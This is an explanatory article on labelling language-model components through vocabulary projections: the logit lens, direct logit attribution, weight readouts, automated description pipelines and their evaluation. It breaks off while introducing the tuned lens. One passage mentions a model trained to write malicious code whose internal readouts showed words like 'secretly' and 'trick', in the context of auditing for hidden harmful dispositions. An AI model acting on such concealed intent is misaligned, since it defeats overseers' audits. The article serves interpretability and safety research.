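# Labelling a model's internal components with its own output vocabulary

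## What a label in the model's own words is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes this prediction through intermediate numbers that come without labels. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers in the field spend much of their time labelling parts of the network, called components, with short descriptions such as "legal language" or "names of capitals".

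One family of methods names a model's internal components using the model's own vocabulary. The last step of a language model turns a vector (a list of numbers) into a score for every word the model can produce. Researchers can apply that step to a vector from elsewhere in the network and see which words score highest. The ranked list of words is the readout, and the label is the description that a person or another model writes from it.

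### From a text to a score for every word

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, where this kind of labelling began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, each embedding is 1,600 numbers long.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and contributes a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

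Heads and neurons add to the vector that reaches them rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and describe it as the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Even heads within the same layer add their vectors independently of each other.

After the last layer, the model normalises the total by rescaling it to a standard size (many models centre it first). It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector per token. The dot product of a token's vector with the normalised total is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

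Neurons are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept may spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are one way to address this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder as a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction is called a feature. The labelling method requires only a vector that is added to a sum, so it works for features as well as for heads and neurons.

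### Why a part can have a score of its own

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each addend and summing afterwards. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to split the logits into one contribution per component. With normalisation left aside:

logits = W_U · embedding + (W_U · output of each head, summed) + (W_U · output of each feed-forward block, summed)

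For example, suppose that vectors have two numbers, and that W_U holds (1, 1) for "tea" and (2, −1) for "rain". One head writes (2, 0) and another writes (−1, 3). The total is (1, 3), which scores 4 for "tea" and −1 for "rain", so the model outputs "tea". On its own, the first head scores 2 for "tea" and 4 for "rain", while the second scores 2 for "tea" and −5 for "rain". The two heads' scores add up to the model's scores. A researcher could fairly label the first head "rain", even though the model outputs "tea".

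Normalisation makes this slightly untrue, because the number by which the model divides depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy is to fix that divisor at its value for the text in question, so that the components' contributions add up again. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers from every GPT-2 model. Predictive quality fell only slightly (a loss of 0.03 in cross-entropy for the largest), and in the altered models a component's score is exactly its direct effect on the output. The score is still an approximation in ordinary models, but the result suggests that normalisation isn't essential to most of what GPT-2 computes.

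The bigger gap is that the score covers only a component's direct effect on the output, while its vector also affects what every later layer computes. In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects that people rely too heavily on the additive picture here. Adding a vector at layer 10 does not simply shift layer 20 by that vector, because the layers between recompute their outputs in non-linear ways. Hewitt concludes that nothing in the architecture makes a mid-network readout valid in advance, and that such methods have to be justified by their results. This seems right. The sum guarantees that every addend has a score for every word, but not that the score describes the addend's effect once the later layers have acted on it.

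Image models have no output vocabulary, but for some of them sentences can serve as labels instead. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushed it away from those of other images' captions. This produced a joint embedding space, in which a photograph of a beach lies close to the sentence "a photo of a beach" and far from "a page of handwriting". If the image network is a transformer, its output is also nearly the sum of the contributions of its heads and feed-forward blocks. A researcher can therefore project one head's contribution into the joint space and look for the nearest sentences. These sentences take the place of the tokens in a language model's built-in vocabulary,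 but the researcher has to supply them.

### What the first readouts looked like

The method for language models goes back to a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applied GPT-2's final step to the residual stream after each layer and printed the top token, a procedure it called the logit lens. The very early layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then better and better guesses, often close to the final answer well before the last layer. In a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the words "model with 175" gave "million" at an intermediate layer, though the model's final prediction was a comma and the actual next word is "billion".

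A model's internal vectors need not be readable in its output vocabulary. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the readouts meaningless. The post offers two reasons why training tends not to produce such a network. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easy option, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, so how well the method works can differ from model to model.

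The same post runs GPT-2 on a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" is about to occur for the second time. The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, so a low rank in a middle layer is poor evidence that the network lacks the information. The information may be at another position in the text, or in a form that W_U does not pick up. The post includes the caveat that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

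Researchers soon applied the projection to smaller parts of the model than the whole residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe its use on the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks before these are added to the stream. The projection also works on weights, without running any text through the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the output vectors of feed-forward layers, which are weights, promote recognisable concepts.

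The logit lens is appealing partly because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. The standard alternative was a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's vectors to detect something specific, such as sentiment. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, note that probing requires a separate probe for each layer, and that each probe has a fixed set of categories. The logit lens uses the model's own output step, so it can produce any word in the vocabulary, including one the researchers hadn't thought of.

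### Three things that "spider" could mean

A label of one or two words leaves out what kind of statement it is. An experiment at Anthropic shows how much can hang on that. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued with "8". In the middle layers the readout contained "spider", a word that occurs neither in the sentence nor in the answer. (They used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that allows for the average effect of the layers in between.)

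Someone could label this piece of the model's internal state in three ways. "Animals that spin webs" would be an input claim, which describes the text that makes the component active. "8" would be an output claim, which describes what the component leads the model to produce. "Spider" would be a content claim, which names the information present at that point. Each label fairly describes this case, though they share no important word. A reader would be wrong to take "spider" as a prediction of the next token or to expect to find the word in the prompt.

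The claims also need different evidence. One tests an input claim by running many texts through the model and noting which ones activate the component. One tests an output claim by strengthening or removing the component and observing how the model's output changes. Content claims are the hardest to support. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". This is strong evidence that the later layers were using a representation of the animal.

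Without such an intervention, a content claim is weak, because decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future tokens from its internal state, yet the task requires no planning. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the logit lens can mislead in both directions, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and may rely on information that never reaches the top of the ranking.

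A projection by itself shows only which tokens' scores the vector would raise if it went straight to the end of the network. Anything beyond that is inference, and how good the inference is depends on where the component sits. Arad and colleagues tested this on sparse autoencoder features from two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In the first half of the network, a feature's top tokens tended to match the tokens that activate it, but strengthening the feature had almost no effect on whether the model produced them. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between did poorly on both counts.

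One feature at layer 8 had a readout made up of spellings of "primary". When Arad and colleagues strengthened it enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though "primary" had just occurred in the text. The label "primary" is correct as a claim about the feature's input but wrong as a claim about its output. Another feature, at layer 22, had a readout made up of forms of "hair", and strengthening it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the two word lists alone.

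### Labels from the texts that activate a component

The more common way to label a feature does not use W_U. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and asks a language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with labels written from vocabulary projections. One feature in the paper is active mostly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. The two descriptions fit together in phrases such as "trade war" or "bidding war", but either label alone would mislead.

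They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the vocabulary label was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, the two labels described complementary aspects of the feature. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The labels for all 100 features had passed both an input test and an output test, so careless labelling can't explain the mismatches.

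Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what activates a feature, while vocabulary labels were generally better at predicting what happens when one amplifies it. Labels that drew on both sources usually did best on both tests. The projection takes much less computation, since it needs only a single matrix multiplication where the other method needs a large dataset. It also covers features that never fire on the dataset, which made up as many as 29% of the features in some of the Gemma 2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels and tokens to write new prompts for a sample of these "dead" features, and activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. However, a projection can only return what the vocabulary can express, and there is no natural word for some features, such as one that tracks position in a sentence.

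How accurate a label needs to be depends on its use. A label that is right half the time may be useful as a first guess for a researcher who will go on to run experiments. A safety audit requires greater accuracy, because the auditor has to decide whether a model has a harmful disposition that its ordinary answers do not reveal. In one promising early result, the readouts from a model that Gurnee and colleagues had trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". But they knew what to look for, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that analyses of this type read a model on prompts that bring out the behaviour. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have no such prompt and no known answer against which to check a suspicious word.

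When is a label in the model's own words evidence about the model, rather than about the projection or the person who read the list? Is that evidence good enough to justify clearing a model for use or holding it back?

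## Projecting a component and writing its label

Much of a label's quality depends on steps taken before anyone interprets the tokens. A researcher chooses a vector, normalises it, multiplies it by W_U, centres the scores, ranks the tokens and looks at both ends of the list. Most of these steps can be done in more than one way, and some of the choices change which tokens rank highest.

### Choosing a vector

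The projection works on any vector of the same length as the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists four suitable objects: the residual stream, the output of one attention head, the output vector of a neuron, and the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. The projection also works on the singular vectors of a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple operations, each of which detects one input direction and writes one output direction with a fixed strength. The output direction can be projected through W_U.

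| Object | Vector to project | Needs a text? | What the list describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer state | Residual stream after a layer, at one position | Yes | What the model would predict if it stopped there |
| Head output | What the head adds at one position | Yes | Tokens the head favours in this text |
| Neuron | Its output vector | No | Tokens it promotes when its activation is positive |
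| Sparse autoencoder feature | Its decoder vector | No | Tokens it promotes when active |
| Singular vector | Output side of one operation in a weight matrix | No | One direction in which the matrix can write |

The model computes new layer states and head outputs for each text, but the other three vectors are weights, which stay fixed after training.

A head's list means something different from a layer's, though people sometimes read them the same way. The state after layer 20 contains everything that earlier layers have written, so its list is a guess at the next token. A head's output is only one of the terms added to that state, so its top token may be far from the model's prediction. The survey's example is a group of "name mover" heads, whose outputs project to the name that correctly completes a sentence, such as "Mary". The researchers who found them also found "negative name mover"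 heads, which push the correct name down, an effect that anyone reading only the top of the list would miss.

### The formulas

For a layer state, the calculation is the logit lens. *VISIT* (2023), which applies it to single vectors throughout the network, writes it in one line:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one position, and Norm is the model's own final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is

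Norm(h) = g × (h − mean of h) / s(h) + b

where s(h) is the standard deviation of the numbers in h, and g and b are learned vectors that apply coordinate by coordinate. Llama and Gemma models skip the mean and b, and divide by the root mean square instead.

For one component on one text, the calculation is direct logit attribution. If c is the vector that the component added and w_t is the row of W_U for token t, then

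contribution of c to token t = w_t · [g × (c − mean of c)] / s(h_final)

The divisor is computed from h_final, the complete residual stream after the last layer, rather than from c. The contributions of all components therefore sum to the model's logit for t, apart from a constant w_t · b that belongs to no component. To find out why a model preferred one token to another, we replace w_t with the difference between the two tokens' rows, which cancels whatever raises both tokens equally.

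A weight is not tied to any input text, so it has no h_final. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) omit normalisation, arguing that it changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead normalise the single vector as though it were the whole stream.

Dar and colleagues' argument holds only for the division. Dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order, so the choice of divisor doesn't affect the list. But subtracting the mean and multiplying by g can both reorder the tokens, and b adds the same set of scores to every component's list. It seems safest to subtract the mean and multiply by g, where the model does so, and to drop b.

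Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked how much normalising a single vector matters. They scored sparse autoencoder features by how strongly each would take part in attention, with and without normalisation, across 128 heads of Gemma 2 9B. The two rankings agreed closely, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the layer. This is reassuring, though the comparison ranks features by attention score, not the tokens on one feature's list.

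All these formulas treat the vector as if it went straight to the end of the network. Corrections for the layers in between replace W_U with something more elaborate and leave the other steps unchanged.

### A neuron and four words

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, its vectors have two numbers each, and normalisation does nothing. A neuron's output vector is (1, 0.5). Its score for "Paris", whose vector is (2, 0), is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The table gives the other scores and the resulting probabilities, assuming each token had a probability of 25% before the neuron added its vector.

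| Token | Vector | Score | Centred score | Probability at activation 1 | Probability at activation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.125 | 49% | 4% |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.625 | 30% | 6% |
| the | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.125 | 18% | 11% |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1.875 | 2% | 79% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a component that added 5 to every token's score would change no probabilities. The signs of the raw scores, three positive and one negative here, therefore don't reliably show which tokens the neuron promotes. Centring removes the shared part of the scores by subtracting their average, which is 0.875 in this example. The centred score for "the" is close to zero, and its probability falls from 25% to 18% as "Paris" and "Rome" take a larger share. Centring doesn't change the order of tokens within a list, but it matters when judging whether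 a token goes up or down, or when comparing two components.

The token "cat", at the bottom of the table, has the largest centred score in absolute value. A researcher could label this neuron "capital cities", but its strongest effect relative to the average token is to make "cat" less likely.

*Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of how neurons behave across languages and tasks, derives why a fixed vector gives a ranking at all. After the neuron's update, a token's probability is proportional to

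exp(w_t · x) × exp(activation × w_t · v)

where x is the stream before the update and v is the neuron's output vector. The first factor is what the token had already, and the second is a multiplier that the neuron applies. At activation 1, the neuron in the example multiplies the weight of "Paris" by about 7.4 and that of "cat" by about 0.37, before everything is rescaled to add up to one. A token that was very unlikely beforehand can top the neuron's list and still be very unlikely afterwards.

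At an activation of −1, every score changes sign, which reverses the list. The neuron that seemed to be about capitals now makes "cat" the most likely token by far. Neuron activations in GPT-2 go only slightly below zero, but in Llama and Gemma models a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. The weights of such a neuron therefore don't show which end of the list it promotes, and finding out requires running texts through the model and checking the sign of the activation. Most sparse autoencoder features can't have negative activations, so they always promote the tokens at the top of their list and suppress those at the bottom.

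### Reading weights without running the model

Researchers have read weights in this way since at least 2021. That year, Elhage and colleagues interpreted attention matrices through the token vectors, in simplified models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Geva, Schuster and colleagues projected the weights of single feed-forward neurons the same year, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues showed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that the lists from neurons' output vectors made sense. Dar and colleagues combined these approaches and extended them to every weight matrix in the network.

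A neuron has an input vector as well as an output vector. The dot product of the input vector with the residual stream determines how active the neuron is. Projecting the input vector onto the token vectors should therefore show which tokens activate the neuron, just as projecting the output vector shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

Attention heads need a table instead of a list, because what a head writes depends on the token it attends to. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) gives the formula as

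M = E · W_VO · U

where E holds the input embeddings, W_VO is the head's own matrix for turning what it attends to into what it writes, and U is the unembedding matrix with one column per token. The entry for "France" and "Paris" would be the score that the head gives to "Paris" when it attends to "France". GPT-2 uses the same token vectors at both ends of the network, but in models that don't, the source token needs the embedding and the target token the unembedding. For GPT-2's vocabulary the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so in practice people look only at the largest.

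The table is also built as if the head received "France" as a bare embedding, but by the middle of the network, earlier layers have added a great deal to that vector. One published variant partly corrects for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward block before building the table.

Dar and colleagues make another approximation. To rewrite the model's internal products exactly in terms of tokens, they would need a true inverse of the embedding matrix. They tried the standard one, the pseudo-inverse, but found that the few highest-scoring tokens then represented the vector badly. The transpose of the embedding matrix did better on this count in GPT-2 medium. They chose it partly for this reason, since a person can read a short list of top tokens but not a ranking of all 50,000.

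Their evidence that the readings are meaningful is uneven but hard to dismiss. When they trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, the top words were ones people use to praise or pan films. They also transferred the weights of a trained review classifier into a different model, using both models' token vectors. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a poor way to build a classifier, but the result would be surprising if the weights' token coordinates were meaningless.

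The main advantage of projecting weights instead of activations is that it covers more components, since no text has to activate them first. The disadvantage is that weights don't show when a component is active, how strongly, or whether it ever is. For a single neuron, the two approaches give the same list up to scale and sign, because the neuron's contribution on any text is its output vector times a number. For a head, they can differ a lot, because its output on a real text mixes information from several positions. *VISIT* therefore projects these text-specific vectors.

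Singular vectors show that labels read from the weights can be far from describing a model's behaviour. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, W_U, which takes five lines of code. Each singular direction has a score for every token, equal up to scale to the result of projecting that direction through W_U. In Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent direction collected English words printed with the long s, which went out of use around 1800. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the leading direction held punctuation and words such as "the" and "to", and a later one held specification terms such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, consisted of Korean characters.

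Miyashita takes these lists as evidence of what the models learned from, and calls for the analysis to become a standard safety check before release. The inference about training data is plausible for something as odd as the long s. The method seems weak as a safety check, though, because it uses only the last matrix. It can show that certain tokens lie close together there, but not that the rest of the model ever produces activations in their direction. Rare tokens can also cluster for reasons mostly unrelated to meaning, which needs a separate check. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because flipping the input and output directions together gives the same matrix. Neither end of the list is therefore really the "top", yet Miyashita prints only the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each vector.

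### From a list to a description

The simplest label is the list of top tokens itself. Liu and Deng print these lists for two features from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. The first has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" near the top, and is easy to label. The second has "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC". This list is just as consistent, but in spelling rather than meaning, so it could belong to a feature for former spouses, for examples, or for words that start with those letters. Printing the raw tokens at least keeps the ambiguity visible.

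Raw lists become unmanageable when there are tens of thousands of features, so most projects hand them to a language model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version VocabProj. For a feature with vector v, they compute

scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

and pass the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes a one-sentence description. They tried four ways of getting the list, using either the encoder or the decoder vector of a feature and either the embedding or the unembedding matrix. Decoder with unembedding did best, though the margins were small for some models.

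The instructions to GPT-4o mini matter as much as the formula. The model is told that the list may contain noise, and it must find a theme shared by the most relevant tokens and output only a specific sentence. It isn't given the option of replying that the tokens have nothing in common, so it will produce a theme even when they don't share one.

One of the paper's examples looks like a case of this. For a feature at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the description from the vocabulary list was about self-reflection, purpose and "the exploration of identity and overarching themes in literature or philosophy". A description of the same feature from a related method refers to the term "general". The list probably contained little of note besides forms of "general", and GPT-4o mini probably added the philosophical themes itself.

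Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, their descriptions also don't separate the two ends of the list, the concepts a feature promotes and those it suppresses. Someone who wants to use a label to predict the direction of a change should give the describing model each end separately and ask for a description of each.

A newer approach replaces the list of tokens with free text. *SAE It Out Loud: Cross Model Feature Labeling with NLA*, a 2026 forum post, uses a language model trained to describe internal vectors in words. The model was trained only on full residual stream vectors, but it also gave fairly coherent descriptions of single feature directions. Free text can express things that no token can, but a reader can't trace a phrase back to a score, so it is harder to tell what came from the feature and what came from the describing model.

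### Scoring the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared VocabProj with two other ways of describing a feature. MaxAct starts from the texts that activate the feature most. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random snippets of text, and bases the description on the tokens whose scores change most. It therefore includes the effect of later layers, which VocabProj ignores. The researchers also combined all three methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw material at once or by concatenating the three finished descriptions.

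They scored each description in two ways. For the input score, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output score, the researchers amplified or reversed the feature at four strengths while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

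The tests covered 4,160 features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 ordinary neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed, with the input score before the slash and the output score after it. Margins of error are about two to three points.

| Description written from | Gemma 2, residual stream features | Gemma 2, feed-forward features | Llama 3.1, residual stream features | Llama 3.1 chat model, neurons |
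|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts (MaxAct) | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary list (VocabProj) | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Changed tokens (TokenChange) | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw material pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

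Input scores should be compared within a column, not across columns. Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most sentences, and a description fails if its feature is inactive on all ten. Neurons are nearly always active to some degree, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 71% for the vocabulary method.

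Activating texts score highest on the input test in every column. The output results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which puts the two output-based methods ahead across all models. The vocabulary list clearly leads for Gemma's residual stream features and Llama's neurons. For Gemma's feed-forward features the difference is within the margin of error, and for Llama's residual stream features the vocabulary list is well behind, at 64.2 against 71.8, while TokenChange roughly ties with activating texts. This is possibly because later layers in Llama change the effect of these features in ways a direct projection can't capture, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

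Combining the sources helps in most cases. For Gemma, the best combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Pooling the raw material gave better input scores, and joining the descriptions gave better output scores. A third variant, in which a model merged the three descriptions into one, did worse than either. Joined descriptions may have an unfair advantage in the output test, because they have three chances to include something that matches and are penalized little for the parts that don't. For Llama's neurons, however, no combination beat the plain vocabulary list on the output test, and the highest input score, 89.8, came from a more laborious version of the activating-text method, which writes several descriptions and keeps the best.

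Language models did most of the judging, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them with people. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. Their ratings mostly showed the same pattern, although the vocabulary descriptions scored somewhat lower on output than in the automatic test. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini was better than human annotators at picking the matching set of texts.

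For someone with limited compute, the number of operations may decide which method to use. Describing every feed-forward neuron of Gemma 2 2B from activating texts takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations with a small text sample. The vocabulary method takes about 3 × 10¹⁴, less than a hundredth of that. For Gemma's residual stream features, a description from the vocabulary list and the changed tokens together came within 3.5 points of activating texts on the input test and was well ahead on the output test. The projection is a reasonable first pass for those features, but it's a poor substitute for activating texts on features from feed-forward layers, where its input score was 21%.

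### Features that match no word

Every method so far assumes that a feature has a description and that the task is to find it. Liu and Deng question this assumption, using only the weights of the model and its sparse autoencoders. They treat each feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream. Each has its own readout:

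input tokens = encoder vector · (embedding matrix, transposed)

output tokens = W_U · Norm(decoder vector)

Gur-Arieh and colleagues dropped the readout from the embedding matrix because it scored worse. Liu and Deng argue that this readout contains different information, since a feature's two vectors often point in different directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is much lower throughout.

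They then count how many features have a coherent list. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and a few tokens account for most of the score. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass on the output side. The share is high in the first layers, drops in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, almost no early features pass on the output side, but more than half do in the final layer. On the input side the trend is reversed, and coherent lists almost disappear after the first third of the network.

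This pattern means that an early Llama feature that gives nonsense when projected through W_U may still have a clear label, which the embedding matrix would reveal.

The percentages mean less than the trend across layers, because they depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one reference layer. Half of the features in Gemma 2 2B pass with looser cutoffs and only a tenth pass with stricter ones, but the trend hardly changes on the output side. The spelling criterion also excludes lists that a person could easily label. A feature that promotes "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" would probably fail, because the words share few letters.

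As a check, they showed another language model the top five tokens of many features and asked whether each set expressed one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the check included only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so the agreement is probably lower for a typical feature.

Liu and Deng tested whether a coherent list predicts anything by removing single features on the text where each was most active and measuring how far the logit of the feature's top token moved. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 when they removed an incoherent feature of similar size at the same position. A change of 0.8 roughly halves or doubles a token's odds, and a change of 7 alters them about a thousandfold.

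Arad and colleagues found that strengthening features in the first half of Gemma 2 had almost no effect on whether the model produced their top tokens. Liu and Deng measured a median change of 1.4 as early as layer 5 of 42, but both results can be true, because a token's logit can move by more than a unit while the token remains far too unlikely for the model to produce it. Liu and Deng also picked features with unusually clear lists and measured them on the texts that suited them best. Arad and colleagues' result is more relevant for anyone who wants a label to predict what the model will write.

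Liu and Deng examined one possible role for the other features, which is steering attention in the next layer. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors computed at this and earlier positions. A feature's decoder vector contributes to both queries and keys. Multiplying it by the next layer's query and key matrices let them calculate how strongly any feature, acting as a query, would attend to any other feature acting as a key.

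Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten targets it attends to most would receive more than 95% of its attention. By this definition, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama. Between 1% and 6% of features are key hubs, which attract a large share of attention from several different queries. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, because they come from a simulation in which every feature competes with all the others, whereas only a small fraction are active on any real text.

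The effects show up on real text. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed where the relevant head attended more than removing a comparable feature did, typically by a factor of around a hundred. Removing a key hub also had a larger effect than removing its comparison feature in about 90% of pairs or more, but the absolute effect was tiny. It changed the average attention from later positions by about a thousandth.

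A feature that affects which earlier words the model attends to can have a precise function without matching any token, either among the tokens that activate it or among those it promotes. W_U can't label that function because its entries correspond only to output tokens. In most layers of both Gemma models, features without a coherent token list were more involved in attention than features with one, although the two groups overlapped considerably. In Llama's early layers, however, features that clearly recognise an input token could also be among the most involved in attention.

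An incoherent list is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing or that the autoencoder failed to learn anything useful. The feature may have a role that the vocabulary has no word for. A labelling pipeline that must return a sentence for every feature will still assign this one a topic, and readers won't be able to tell from the label alone whether the evidence supports it.

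## Correcting for the layers in between

A mid-network vector can also produce an incoherent word list because training fitted W_U to the output of the last layer. The layers in between may change which words the vector makes more likely.

### When the coordinates change

The neuron in the four-word example had the output vector (1, 0.5), and its top word was "Paris". Suppose the later layers add (−1.5, 0.5) in response to this vector. The vector that arrives at the end of the network is then (−0.5, 1), which gives different scores.

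| Token | Vector in W_U | Score of (1, 0.5) | Score of (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| the | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 |

The top word is now "the", and "Paris" has dropped to the bottom. The label "capital cities" describes the neuron's direct effect but not its total effect. If the later layers give every vector the same quarter turn, we can correct the label by applying that turn before multiplying by W_U. The corrections below all put a matrix between the vector and W_U in this way, but they differ in how the matrix is found.

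Representations do drift between layers in real networks. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured which coordinates of the residual stream vary together at each layer. In the open model Pythia 12B, this pattern changed smoothly with depth, so distant layers resembled each other less than neighbouring ones did. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. In some layers but not others, a few coordinates had far larger variance than the rest. The later layers may also add a vector that is far from zero on average. The logit lens leaves this vector out, although the rest of the network may depend on it.

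This matters more for some models than others. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a similar open model, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, which a researcher could easily mistake for a prediction.

They also found that the logit lens favours certain words whatever the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities over a large sample of text, then compared the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 12B and a Pythia model about 75 times smaller was 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore top a middle layer's list because the lens ranks it highly for most inputs.

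### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A · h + b))

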